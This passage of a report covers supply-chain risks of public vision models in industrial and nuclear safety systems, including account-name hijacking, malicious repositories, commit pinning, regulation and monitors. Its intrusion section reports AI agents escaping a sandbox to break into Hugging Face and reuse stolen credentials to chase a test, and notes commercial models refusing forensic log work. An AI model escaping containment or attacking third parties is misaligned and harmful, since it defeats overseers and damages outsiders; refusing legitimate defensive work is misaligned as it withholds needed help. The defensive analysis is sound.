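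None of these surveys includes a separate count of malicious vision models. A vision model chosen at random would probably be safe, but people search for a name they know, and attackers can register names that look right.

### Names that change hands

A model's address on Hugging Face is the account name followed by the model name, as in "AIOrg/Translator_v1". Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found that when an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register the name again. The new owner could then create a model with the old name, and every program that used the old address would get the new model. Expired domain names expose image datasets in the same way.

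When a model is deleted, programs that request it normally fail until someone recreates it, which gives users some warning. Replacing a transferred model is harder to notice because downloads never fail. If one company buys another and moves its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so existing programs keep working. If the buyer later deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and replace the redirect with their own model, which users then download.

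Unit 42 tested this on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models on rented computers. Both still offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the computers that ran them, then removed the code. On Vertex AI, a check mark next to a model meant that Google had verified that it could be deployed, not who currently owned the name.

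Since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for abandoned models and blocked their deployment. Unit 42 also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names anyone could claim. Some of these references were in default settings and example notebooks, so a builder who copies an old tutorial may include one without having chosen the model.

Other attackers invent a plausible name. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's description copied OpenAI's nearly word for word. The repository included instructions to run an accompanying script, which on Windows downloaded a program that stole passwords and browser sessions.

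The repository had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). HiddenLayer considered these figures almost certainly inflated, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so the number of victims is unknown. Popularity is one of the few things a stranger can see about a repository, and here somebody had apparently faked it. The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar script.

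Safetensors would not have helped these users, because the malware came through a script they ran themselves. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to treat the whole computer as compromised, wipe it and replace every stored password and token. If one of those tokens allowed uploads to the builder's own Hugging Face account, the attacker could also change the models the builder's customers download.

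### Pinning an exact revision

Hugging Face keeps repositories in Git, a system that records every change as a commit. Git computes a 40-digit hexadecimal identifier for each commit from the files, the description of the change and the previous commit's identifier, so changing any file changes the identifier. For a large weights file, the commit contains the file's SHA-256 hash instead of the file.

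A program that asks for a model by name alone gets the newest commit. To pin the model, the builder adds the identifier of the commit they tested:

`from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="<40-digit commit identifier>")`

If a program pins a model to a specific commit, it still fetches the tested version after the owner updates the model. If an attacker takes over the account name and uploads something different, the requested commit does not exist there and the download fails. An attacker could copy the original history to keep the download working, but the builder would then receive the original file. Pinning should also have closed the 0.3-second gap in diffusers, if both steps asked for the same commit.

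The revision setting also accepts a label, such as a version number, but the owner can move a label to another commit, so the builder should use the identifier. Model code from a second repository needs its own pin. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen commit is already malicious. A None.py file in that commit would still have run, and a backdoor in the backbone would remain.

Pinning a commit also doesn't help if the model disappears from the hub. Unit 42 recommends that production systems scan and check a model, then keep a copy in storage they control. The builder of the guard should store the full repository at the pinned commit, compute the SHA-256 hash of each file, and let the training scripts read only from the copy. The scripts then don't depend on the hub being available or serving unaltered files.

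### The break-in of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack and got in by uploading a malicious dataset. The break-in matters even to builders who pin their downloads, because they still rely on the hub the first time they fetch a model.

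Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets, for example to show their first rows on the website, so they opened files from strangers, with the same kind of risk that a builder faces. The company's later technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes two ways in, which the security monitoring company Elastic summarises. One dataset file pointed to files on the server's own disk, and the server returned their contents, including secret credentials. Another dataset's settings contained text that the server executed as a template, which let the agent run commands.

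From there the agent gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

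Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). It described its own software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) as "verified clean", which is a stronger statement. A company can check a limited number of its own packages one by one, but outsiders own most of the millions of models on the hub, and only they know for certain what they uploaded.

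In a later account, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) reports that the intruder read five customer datasets and operational records of search queries. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with two tests of hacking ability. No other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

### How the company checked

Hugging Face investigated the break-in mainly from logs. The first sign came from its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then used other language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the sequence, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Commercial models refused much of this work because it contained attack commands, so Hugging Face ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead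 of days.

According to passages quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face was able to recover these from logs the agent had left on an outside service for running code. The reconstruction is unusually detailed evidence of an intruder's behaviour, but it can't show actions that left no record. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package was published does not mean the intruder lacked the access to publish one.

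A second record of the break-in exists because the intruder belonged to another company. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and made this public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

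OpenAI had been measuring how well its models, with some safeguards switched off, could exploit software flaws. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they escaped through a flaw in the internal server that supplied their software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face might host material that would help them solve the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one group of computers.

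OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts broadly agree, which makes the finding about public models more credible than Hugging Face's word alone. OpenAI had reasons to limit what it disclosed, but it also had the agents' records, which a criminal attacker would not have supplied. METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their analysis focuses on how the agents cooperated, so it is not an independent inspection of the hub's files.

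The damage was also limited because the agents wanted answers to a test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to alter a popular vision backbone would have behaved differently, and it is unclear from the published findings whether that intruder would have succeeded.

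### Stolen accounts

According to OpenAI's report, on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. This matters more to a model's users than the server break-in does. In a separate episode in May, agents had used six exposed tokens to try to create a repository on the site.

Anyone who finds such a token can upload files as its owner without breaking into Hugging Face. The altered model would keep its account name and download count, and the change would appear as an ordinary commit in its history. If the new weights were in safetensors and contained only a backdoor, malware scanners would find no malicious code. A builder who had pinned the earlier commit would be unaffected. A signature could expose the change if the publisher's signing key or identity was separate from the stolen account,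 but few publishers on the hub sign their models.

The July break-in does not directly affect the press guard, because the guard's weights came from PyTorch's own server. If the metalworks had instead downloaded a DINOv2 backbone from Hugging Face on 12 July, it could ask a colleague or another company for the hash of a June copy and compare it with the hash of its own file. Matching hashes would rule out tampering during the break-in. If no earlier copy existed, the metalworks would have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. A plant that had deleted its original download to save disk space could not make this comparison.

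### Depending on one hub

In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies used the site, and that users had shared at least 3 million models and 500,000 datasets on it, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The sale had not closed by 4 December. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still aim to close it in the first half of 2027 and need regulators' approval. The companies say Hugging Face will stay independent and will not favour Nvidia's chips.

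The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry concerns competition, and such inquiries often lead to nothing. The distribution point is also a security concern, whoever owns it, because a single break-in, faulty scanner or change to the rules on account names can affect everyone who downloads from the site.

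Switching to another catalogue may not reduce that dependence. Unit 42 found that Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Kaggle all offered models from Hugging Face, including some with abandoned account names. Matching files in two catalogues may have been copied from the same place. For an independent comparison, the builder needs a hash from the original developers' site or paper, or from someone who downloaded the file earlier.

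A guard with a life of 15 years will probably outlast some of the sources its builder downloaded files from. Owners change, accounts close, and a publisher may withdraw a model, as Runway ML did with Stable Diffusion. The builder can test whether the plant is ready for this by disconnecting the training computer from the network and rebuilding the guard from stored files. If a script stops because it needs a settings file from Hugging Face, the stored copy is incomplete. Finding this out early lets the builder download the file while the site still has it.

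## Government rules for AI in industrial control networks

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on using AI in industrial control networks, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven partners: the US National Security Agency, the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Following the advice is voluntary. European law imposes duties, but most start only in 2027 or 2028.

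### Where the guard sits in the plant

Engineers often use the Purdue Model to sort a plant's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The first two columns below follow CISA's version, and the third applies it to the metalworks.

| Level | What belongs there | At the metalworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Camera, light curtain, relay, press motor |
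| 1: local controllers | Automatic control of one machine or line | The small computer that runs the guard |
| 2: local supervision | Operator screens and control systems for one line | The screen that shows when the press stopped |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and stored process records | The log of stops across the site |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computing | The workstation on which the builder trained the guard |

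The agencies already expect AI at level 1, for example in a controller that runs a small pretrained model to spot anomalies or keep equipment in a safe state. The builder makes the model file at level 4 and runs it at level 1, so the file has to cross three boundaries. The agencies also count any OT system with at least one AI component as "AI-enabled", so their advice covers the whole press installation, including the relay and the light curtain.

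### Choosing a system and questioning the supplier

The advice has four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to learn how AI fails and to decide whether to buy a system, develop one or have a vendor adapt one. An operator who builds a guard on a public detector has less than the "complete control" over design that CISA attributes to in-house development. The agencies also want staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They don't rule out vision networks, but they warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone.

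The second principle starts by asking whether an established technology would do the job. For the press, that means considering the light curtain before the camera. If the plant still wants the camera, CISA lists what to demand from the vendor:

- a software bill of materials and an account of the supply chain of the AI models, including where they are hosted
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately
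- a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data
- operation on site, without a constant internet connection
- a way for the operator to switch AI features off

The warning is the most valuable of these for a system built on a public backbone, because someone may discover a flaw in the backbone years after installation. The demand about models is weaker, because a vendor could answer "PyTorch's download server" without mentioning ImageNet or COCO. The agencies say in a footnote that the minimum contents of a bill of materials are the same for AI as for other software, and they point to a G7 paper for possible additions. A bill of materials that meets the minimum could therefore omit the training data.

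The agencies' guidance on training data mostly concerns the plant's own data. They advise operators to protect engineering drawings, asset lists and process measurements, and they note that measurements used in training may remain "(statistically)" in the model. They briefly mention data poisoning among the abuses to guard against.

### Data out, models in

CISA prefers push-based designs, in which a program inside the plant sends selected data out and nothing outside has a standing connection in. The guard's computer could send its stop counts and a few sample pictures to a storage server between the plant and the office, and the builder would collect them from there. When data go on to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and audited storage along the way.

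This keeps the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant, but the builder can no longer log in to fix the guard. Every new model has to be brought in deliberately, by a separate path.

### Testing, oversight and fallback

The most concrete part of the third principle, which covers governance, is a sequence of tests. Operators should test first on equipment meant only for testing, then on realistic equipment that is not in production, and only then in the live plant. For the guard, the builder could first replay recorded video on a workstation, then connect the real computer and relay to a lamp instead of the motor, and finally walk under the camera at the press. The agencies admit that international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards industry requires.

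Under the fourth principle, operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision. A press guard must act too quickly for that, so the closest option is to let the camera stop the press and have a person restart it. This doesn't help with the most dangerous failure, when the camera misses a person, because the guard then takes no action that anyone could review. CISA also suggests using the output of alternative sensors to create points where people can intervene, and the light curtain fits that role.

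The agencies want AI systems to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation when set thresholds are crossed. Manual operation is harmless if the AI only predicts when a generator needs servicing. At the metalworks, the worst fallback would be a press running with no guard, so the system has to fall back to the light curtain or stop the press.

The plant can also use the curtain's log to set the threshold. Suppose 20 people a day enter the marked area and the camera normally misses one in 1,000. In a week of 140 entries, the chance of two or more misses is about 0.9 per cent. If the log shows that the camera missed two people in one week, the plant has good reason to stop relying on the camera and investigate.

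### The Australian advice on models and datasets

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), published two months earlier, deals more directly with public models. It advises organisations to choose trusted providers but still treat everything from the web as untrusted. It also advises them to prefer file formats that cannot run code and to use safe loading options, which for the guard means safetensors and PyTorch's weights-only loading. It recommends checking hashes or signatures too, but warns that these do not reveal changes made before publication.

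Some of the directorate's other suggestions are harder to apply. One is a reproducible build, in which the publisher releases a model's components with instructions, and users assemble the model themselves and compare checksums. This works for software, but two training runs on graphics processors usually produce slightly different weights even without tampering, so their hashes would differ. The directorate also suggests training several models on different data and investigating any that disagree. This could expose a poor model, but a backdoored one would disagree with the others only on pictures that contained the trigger.

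The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on refining a model needs the most caution. The Directorate writes that pruning, compression and fine-tuning before use can reduce some poisoning and some malware hidden in the weights. Changing the weights may well scramble hidden code, but Jin and colleagues' backdoor survived both pruning and fine-tuning, so a builder should not record either as a defence against a tampered backbone.

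The directorate also cites research in which around 25 per cent of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The figure probably reflects what organisations suspected, since a working backdoor causes no symptoms and few could know they had been victims.

### One model file's route into an isolated network

Neither document gives a procedure for bringing a downloaded model into an isolated network. The procedure below combines the agencies' general advice with steps inferred from the earlier cases, and neither document makes any of it compulsory.

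| Step | What the builder does | Recommended | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetches the detector from its original publisher | Trusted sources (Australian Signals Directorate) | Record the address, version and date |
| Quarantine | Moves the file to a machine with no network connection or stored passwords | Testing models in isolation (Smith and Ingram) | Wipe the machine afterwards |
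| Hash check | Compares the full hash with the publisher's | Checksums or signatures (Australian Signals Directorate) | Get the hash from an independent place |
| Conversion | Saves the weights as safetensors | Formats that cannot run code (Australian Signals Directorate) | Compare every weight before and after |
| Offline test | Tests the finished guard away from the live press | Staged testing (CISA) | Test the rounded file |
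| Approval | Has a named person accept the result | Clear roles and responsibilities (CISA) | Write the file's hash on the form |
| Transfer | Carries the file into the plant | Existing, approved connection paths (CISA) | Carry the hash separately |
| Rollback | Keeps the previous version ready | Known good state and backups (CISA) | Rehearse the restoration |

The hash check has to come before conversion, because the converted file no longer matches any file the publisher released. Saving the weights as safetensors changes only the file format, so a short script can compare all 41,755,286 numbers in the old and new files, which should be identical.

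Between conversion and the offline test, the builder fine-tunes the model, exports it to ONNX and rounds its weights to 8 bits. Because these steps change the weights, the builder can then compare only the model's behaviour, by running the full-size and rounded versions on the same recorded video and checking each frame where they disagree. The plant receives the rounded version, so the approval form should include that file's hash.

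If the plant has a controlled link to the office, CISA recommends that new connections go through the existing demilitarised zone (a buffer network between the two) or jump host (a guarded computer that engineers must log in through). If there is no link, an engineer carries the files in on a disc. The hash should travel separately, on paper. Inside the plant, the engineer computes the hash again and compares all 64 digits before installing anything.

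Restoring the old weights alone may not restore the earlier guard, because the plant also needs the matching settings file, stopping rule and version of the program that runs the network. Even a complete restoration may not help if the problem is a backdoor in the public backbone, since the earlier guard has the same backbone and possibly the same backdoor. The plant must then rely on the light curtain until the builder has trained a replacement from a different source.

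### Quick patches and a frozen configuration

CISA tells operators to apply updates and patches regularly, keep refining their models with new plant data, and test thoroughly before anything reaches production. A plant can do all of this with a model that forecasts maintenance, but every change to a safety device weakens the evidence that the device works.

At 30 seconds per entry, the guard's earlier test of 3,000 entries would take 25 hours of walking past the camera. A plant that repeated it for every monthly update would need 300 hours of testing a year and would have to stop normal production on the press each time. But if the plant never updates the guard, the guard keeps every flaw that researchers publish during its 15 years of use.

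The builder can reduce the conflict by asking who could reach each flaw. Flaws on the training computer, such as those in diffusers, deserve a prompt fix because that machine handles files from strangers and the installed guard doesn't depend on it. A flaw in the guard's code for processing camera pictures is urgent, since anyone in front of the lens can supply input. A flaw in a network feature that the plant has disabled can wait for the next planned outage.

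Code and weights also need different treatment. After patching the code, the builder can replay stored video through the old and new versions with the same weights. If the detections agree on every frame, most of the original evidence still holds, except for evidence about the steps between the lens and the point where recording starts. This method doesn't work for a flaw in the weights. If somebody publishes a printed patch that hides people from PyTorch's detector, the builder has to retrain the model and do another 25 hours of walking tests.

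### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and able to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. The attacks it lists include poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must take measures against these attacks where appropriate. The provider does not have to prove that the weights contain no backdoor, and TrojAI's results suggest that such proof is impossible.

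The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and delayed these duties. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the main grounds for classing a system as high-risk. The component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure must endanger them. The press guard meets both conditions, while a camera that only rejects scratched panels meets neither. A camera that inspects welds on a pressure vessel probably qualifies, even if its owner calls it quality control, because a missed crack could kill someone.

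| System | Rules on poisoned data and tampered models | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, including in critical infrastructure | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices | Article 15 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery, such as the press guard | Requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

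The last row reflects a late change, in which lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, so Article 15 will not apply to the press guard itself. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, says a manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment instead of two.

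In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that the change leaves machine makers without equivalent AI-specific duties for now. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and keeps no record of why. The objection is partly about the delay, since under the new timetable Article 15 would not have covered products before August 2028 anyway. Its stronger objection is that nobody knows how completely the Commission will copy the requirements.

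The new requirements could also miss their deadline. According to an annotated copy of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Parliament and the Council can each block them within two months, or four if either asks for more time. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt them by the start of April 2028. Until specific standards exist, machine makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

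The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market from the first sale of its type and model, so a supplier can keep selling identical units after the cutoff. This gives suppliers a legal reason to keep an old backbone, because replacing it would probably count as a significant change, while patching a library without changing the weights probably would not. For the press guard, much depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

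### The Cyber Resilience Act and free components

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It would apply to a builder who sells the guard, but probably not to a metalworks that made one only for itself. As adopted, the act requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. This duty starts on 11 September 2026, and the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and list the product's main software components. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security fixes separately from new features, which suits a guard whose weights should stay frozen.

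People who publish free and open-source software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties. A manufacturer that builds a free component into a product must take due care in choosing it and must tell its maintainers about any vulnerability found in it. Lawmakers had program code in mind, so it is less clear how the Act treats a file of model weights that has not been built into a product.

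Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares the builder from proving the same thing twice, but an assessor used to software could check every library and overlook the model's weights.

### When the author is anonymous

The EU's AI Act normally requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. PyTorch's developers publish under such a licence, so they would not owe a provider any documents about the detector. The maker of a complete AI system, such as a people-counting camera, can state that nobody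 may turn it into a high-risk system, and then need not help a builder who does so anyway.

A model from an unknown account on Hugging Face is a harder case. More than a quarter of the popular models that Erfan and colleagues examined had no recorded licence. Without a licence, the exemption may not apply, and the builder would then need a signed agreement with someone they can't identify. That is reason enough to choose another model for a high-risk system.

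An open licence lets the builder use a pretrained model file, but nobody takes responsibility for it. CISA's demands are written for vendors who can sign contracts and send warnings, and an anonymous uploader does neither. The builder who sells a guard that uses the model becomes responsible to the authorities for its weights as well as its wiring. Because the builder may go out of business while the guard is still in use, the plant should ask for the stored files, training scripts and test records at the time of sale.

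## Nuclear sites: arguing that a system with a public model is safe

Stored files and test records matter even more at a nuclear site, because the operator has to convince a regulator that the risks are under control. In Britain the operator does this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, the consultancy Adelard studied how AI might fit into safety cases. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) lists possible uses of computer vision, including finding anomalies in inspection images, controlling access and detecting intruders.

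Suppose a site wants to inspect the welds of a storage tank that radiation makes hard to approach. A remotely operated camera photographs the welds, a detector marks possible cracks, and an inspector decides which welds need a closer look. The builder fine-tuned the detector on 2,000 photographs from the site, starting from the same public weights as the press guard. The detector doesn't control any equipment, so its dangerous failure is leaving a crack unmarked.

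Adelard mostly uses "pre-trained" for a model that stops learning before deployment, as opposed to one that keeps learning in service. By this definition, even a network that the site had trained entirely by itself would be pre-trained. In a few passages the word means someone else's model that a builder adapts, which is the sense used here. So when Adelard states that it assumes pre-trained systems, it is assuming that their weights are frozen, which does not amount to approving the use of public models.

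### Where design intent gets lost

Engineers gain confidence in conventional software by tracing each requirement to the part that fulfils it. If a valve must close above 80 degrees, a reviewer can find the line of code responsible and a tester can try 79 and 81. A trained network has no line of code that a reviewer can match to a requirement. The crack finder is required only to mark cracks, and Adelard argues that the training data then serve as the real specification. If none of the 2,000 photographs shows a crack beside a bracket, the specification leaves out a kind of crack that the system is required to mark.

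Repairs are unpredictable for the same reason. The builder can add photographs of cracks beside brackets and retrain the network, but this changes its behaviour on every weld and may introduce errors on welds with no bracket nearby.

When a crack finder is built on a public model, its behaviour depends partly on training data that people outside the project chose. The makers of ImageNet and COCO chose pictures of dogs and buses for their own purposes, and those pictures still affect what the crack finder's early layers respond to.

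British nuclear policy expects two kinds of support for a computer-based system. Production excellence means showing good work at every stage, from the specification to the commissioned system. Independent confidence-building measures are a separate, thorough assessment of the result. Adelard finds both difficult for AI, because good practice in training networks is unsettled and assessors can do little with a trained model except test it. Public weights add to the difficulty because the site has no record of production excellence for the ImageNet and COCO training. It has to rely more on tests, and ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor.

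Testing is also limited by the number of real cracks available. Suppose the site has 300 photographs of real cracks that were not used in training, and the detector marks them all. By the rule of thumb used for the press guard, its miss rate on similar cracks is probably below 1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cracks, all detected, and a site is unlikely to have that many. Testers of conventional software can concentrate on boundary values, such as 80 degrees, because behaviour between them is predictable, but a network can fail on a picture that lies between two it handles correctly. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the demonstrated reliability of conventional software.

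### Arguing from the whole system

That conclusion does not rule out AI. Adelard bases the safety argument on the whole system, including the people, instead of the model alone, and offers three claims that an operator can combine.

- **The plant can tolerate the AI's mistakes.** If the crack finder only chose the order in which the inspector viewed the photographs, and the inspector always viewed all of them, a bad order would cost time and nothing else.
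- **Something else prevents the harm.** An inspector or a second kind of test might find the cracks that the detector missed.
- **The AI removes more risk than it adds.** A camera might spare workers from entering a radioactive area, for instance, even if it is slightly worse than they are at spotting cracks.

The last claim fits the British legal test, under which an operator must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). But supporting that claim requires some estimate of how often the AI will fail, and a backdoor has no natural failure rate because an attacker decides when to use it. For a model with an unknown history, the other two claims are safer to rely on, because they can hold whatever caused the mistake.

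Tolerating mistakes is not enough. Adelard points out that a random number generator with the same limits on its output would be just as harmless as the AI. The operator still has to show that the AI does something useful, which makes the 300 cracks relevant again.

### What a monitor can limit

A monitor is a simpler device or program that watches an AI system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Adelard distinguishes between monitors that watch the AI's surroundings and inputs, its internal state, or its outputs. The system's normal working conditions should lie within both the region where testing has shown that the AI is effective and the region where the system as a whole is safe.

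An input monitor is well suited to detecting a dim lamp in the crack finder. If the pictures become too dark, the system can label the weld "not inspected" and leave it to the inspector. The system is then outside the region where it is effective, but it is still safe. However, the monitor would not detect a backdoor trigger in a well-lit picture, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on current methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

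Monitoring a model's internal state often means reading its confidence score. Adelard warns that this score is not a probability and should not be used in a reliability calculation. The score is even less useful if someone has tampered with the network, because the tampered network produces it. Gu and colleagues' tampered network misread the stop sign with high confidence.

Limits on outputs work well for machines that move. A monitor can keep the robot that carries the camera inside a marked area, whether the command to leave came from a bug, poor training or a backdoor. The crack finder's output is harder to limit, because the dangerous error is a wrong "no crack", and "no crack" is the right answer for nearly every weld. To catch that error, a monitor would have to find cracks that the model missed. The site could photograph a plate with a known crack before each inspection, which would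 expose a dirty lens or the wrong weights file, but a backdoored model would pass that check.

It is easier to argue that access control is safe because one of its errors does fairly little harm. Adelard gives the example of biasing a face recognition system towards refusing entry, which would leave some employees stuck at a gate. Biasing an intrusion detector towards alarms is riskier, since guards who see too many false alarms may ignore a real one. ONR has known about attacks on person detectors for some time. Its 2021 report *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, also written by Adelard, illustrates an adversarial T-shirt that can hide its wearer from YOLOv2. A site that uses such a detector therefore needs another kind of sensor on the same boundary.

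### Data from the site and data from strangers

Adelard proposes that a safety case should argue separately that the data are relevant to the task, that they are trustworthy, and that there are enough of them to cover the conditions in which the system will work. These claims fail in different ways.

The site's own photographs are relevant, but few show the conditions that matter most, because cracks are rare. Adelard suggests deliberately over-representing rare events such as leaks. It also describes a medical network that could learn to recognise a hospital's name on an X-ray instead of the illness, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. The crack finder could make the same mistake if one contractor had photographed most of the cracked welds and left a distinctive marker in each picture.

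Public image collections are large and varied, but their pictures differ from those taken at the site. Adelard notes that the difference is easier to judge if the original sources are known, which they may not be.

Adelard says that many third-party pretrained models lack provenance for their code or training data, which leaves room for accidental or malicious backdoors. It still considers that fine-tuning one may keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) in many applications, particularly lower-hazard ones where building an equally good model would take disproportionate effort. It also wants enough detail about the training data and intended operating conditions to show that they are relevant, along with the usual precautions for third-party components.

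An operator could meet Adelard's request for detail and still know nothing about tampering. A name such as "ImageNet" is enough to discuss relevance, since anyone can look up what ImageNet contains. It is not very relevant to weld inspection, although its edges and textures may help. Assessing trustworthiness requires the files themselves and a record of the training run. The precautions for third-party components therefore have to address tampering.

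### Configuration control and updates

Configuration control means recording the version of everything that goes into a system, and changing nothing without a review. Adelard extends it to the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process and the final model. Even the order of the training pictures can affect the result.

The crack finder's builder can record all of this for the 2,000 photographs and the fine-tuning run. For the public weights, the builder has only a file and its hash, which are enough to prove which weights were used but not to reproduce them.

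When conventional software changes, engineers work out which parts the update affects and retest those. Adelard expects almost any change to an AI system's training to require complete revalidation of the model. A change in the surroundings can also require it, because a new lamp, for example, may make the old test photographs unrepresentative. Following the advice from CISA and its partners to keep refining models with new plant data would therefore require a lot of revalidation at a nuclear site. Adelard suggests that AI may only be feasible where the operator expects very few changes, and that operators should settle this question while developing the system.

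### What the regulators have asked for

In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper contains no requirements or formal guidance, and one regulator's approval of a system does not bind the others. It recommends the simplest technology that will do the job, and several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer.

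The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. The crack finder belongs with systems whose errors could significantly affect safety if unnoticed, but whose output a person can check before anyone acts on it. The regulators want a robust checking process for these systems. They also write that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure.

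The regulators come closest to addressing public models when they discuss moving a model from one setting to another. For example, a vision model that detects fire in an ordinary building might be moved to a room full of safety equipment, or a weld inspection model might be used on a different type of weld. The regulators ask developers to understand the limits of the original training data before such a move. They also name third-party AI, transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another) and "off-label use" as risks to consider. In that passage, they do not say what an operator should demand from the third party, or what to do when there is nobody to ask.

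The regulators treat security separately and expect AI to give attackers more openings than conventional software does. They mention that attackers could use training data to target a system. CNSC describes AI's security challenges as comparable to those of conventional software and in some cases more significant.

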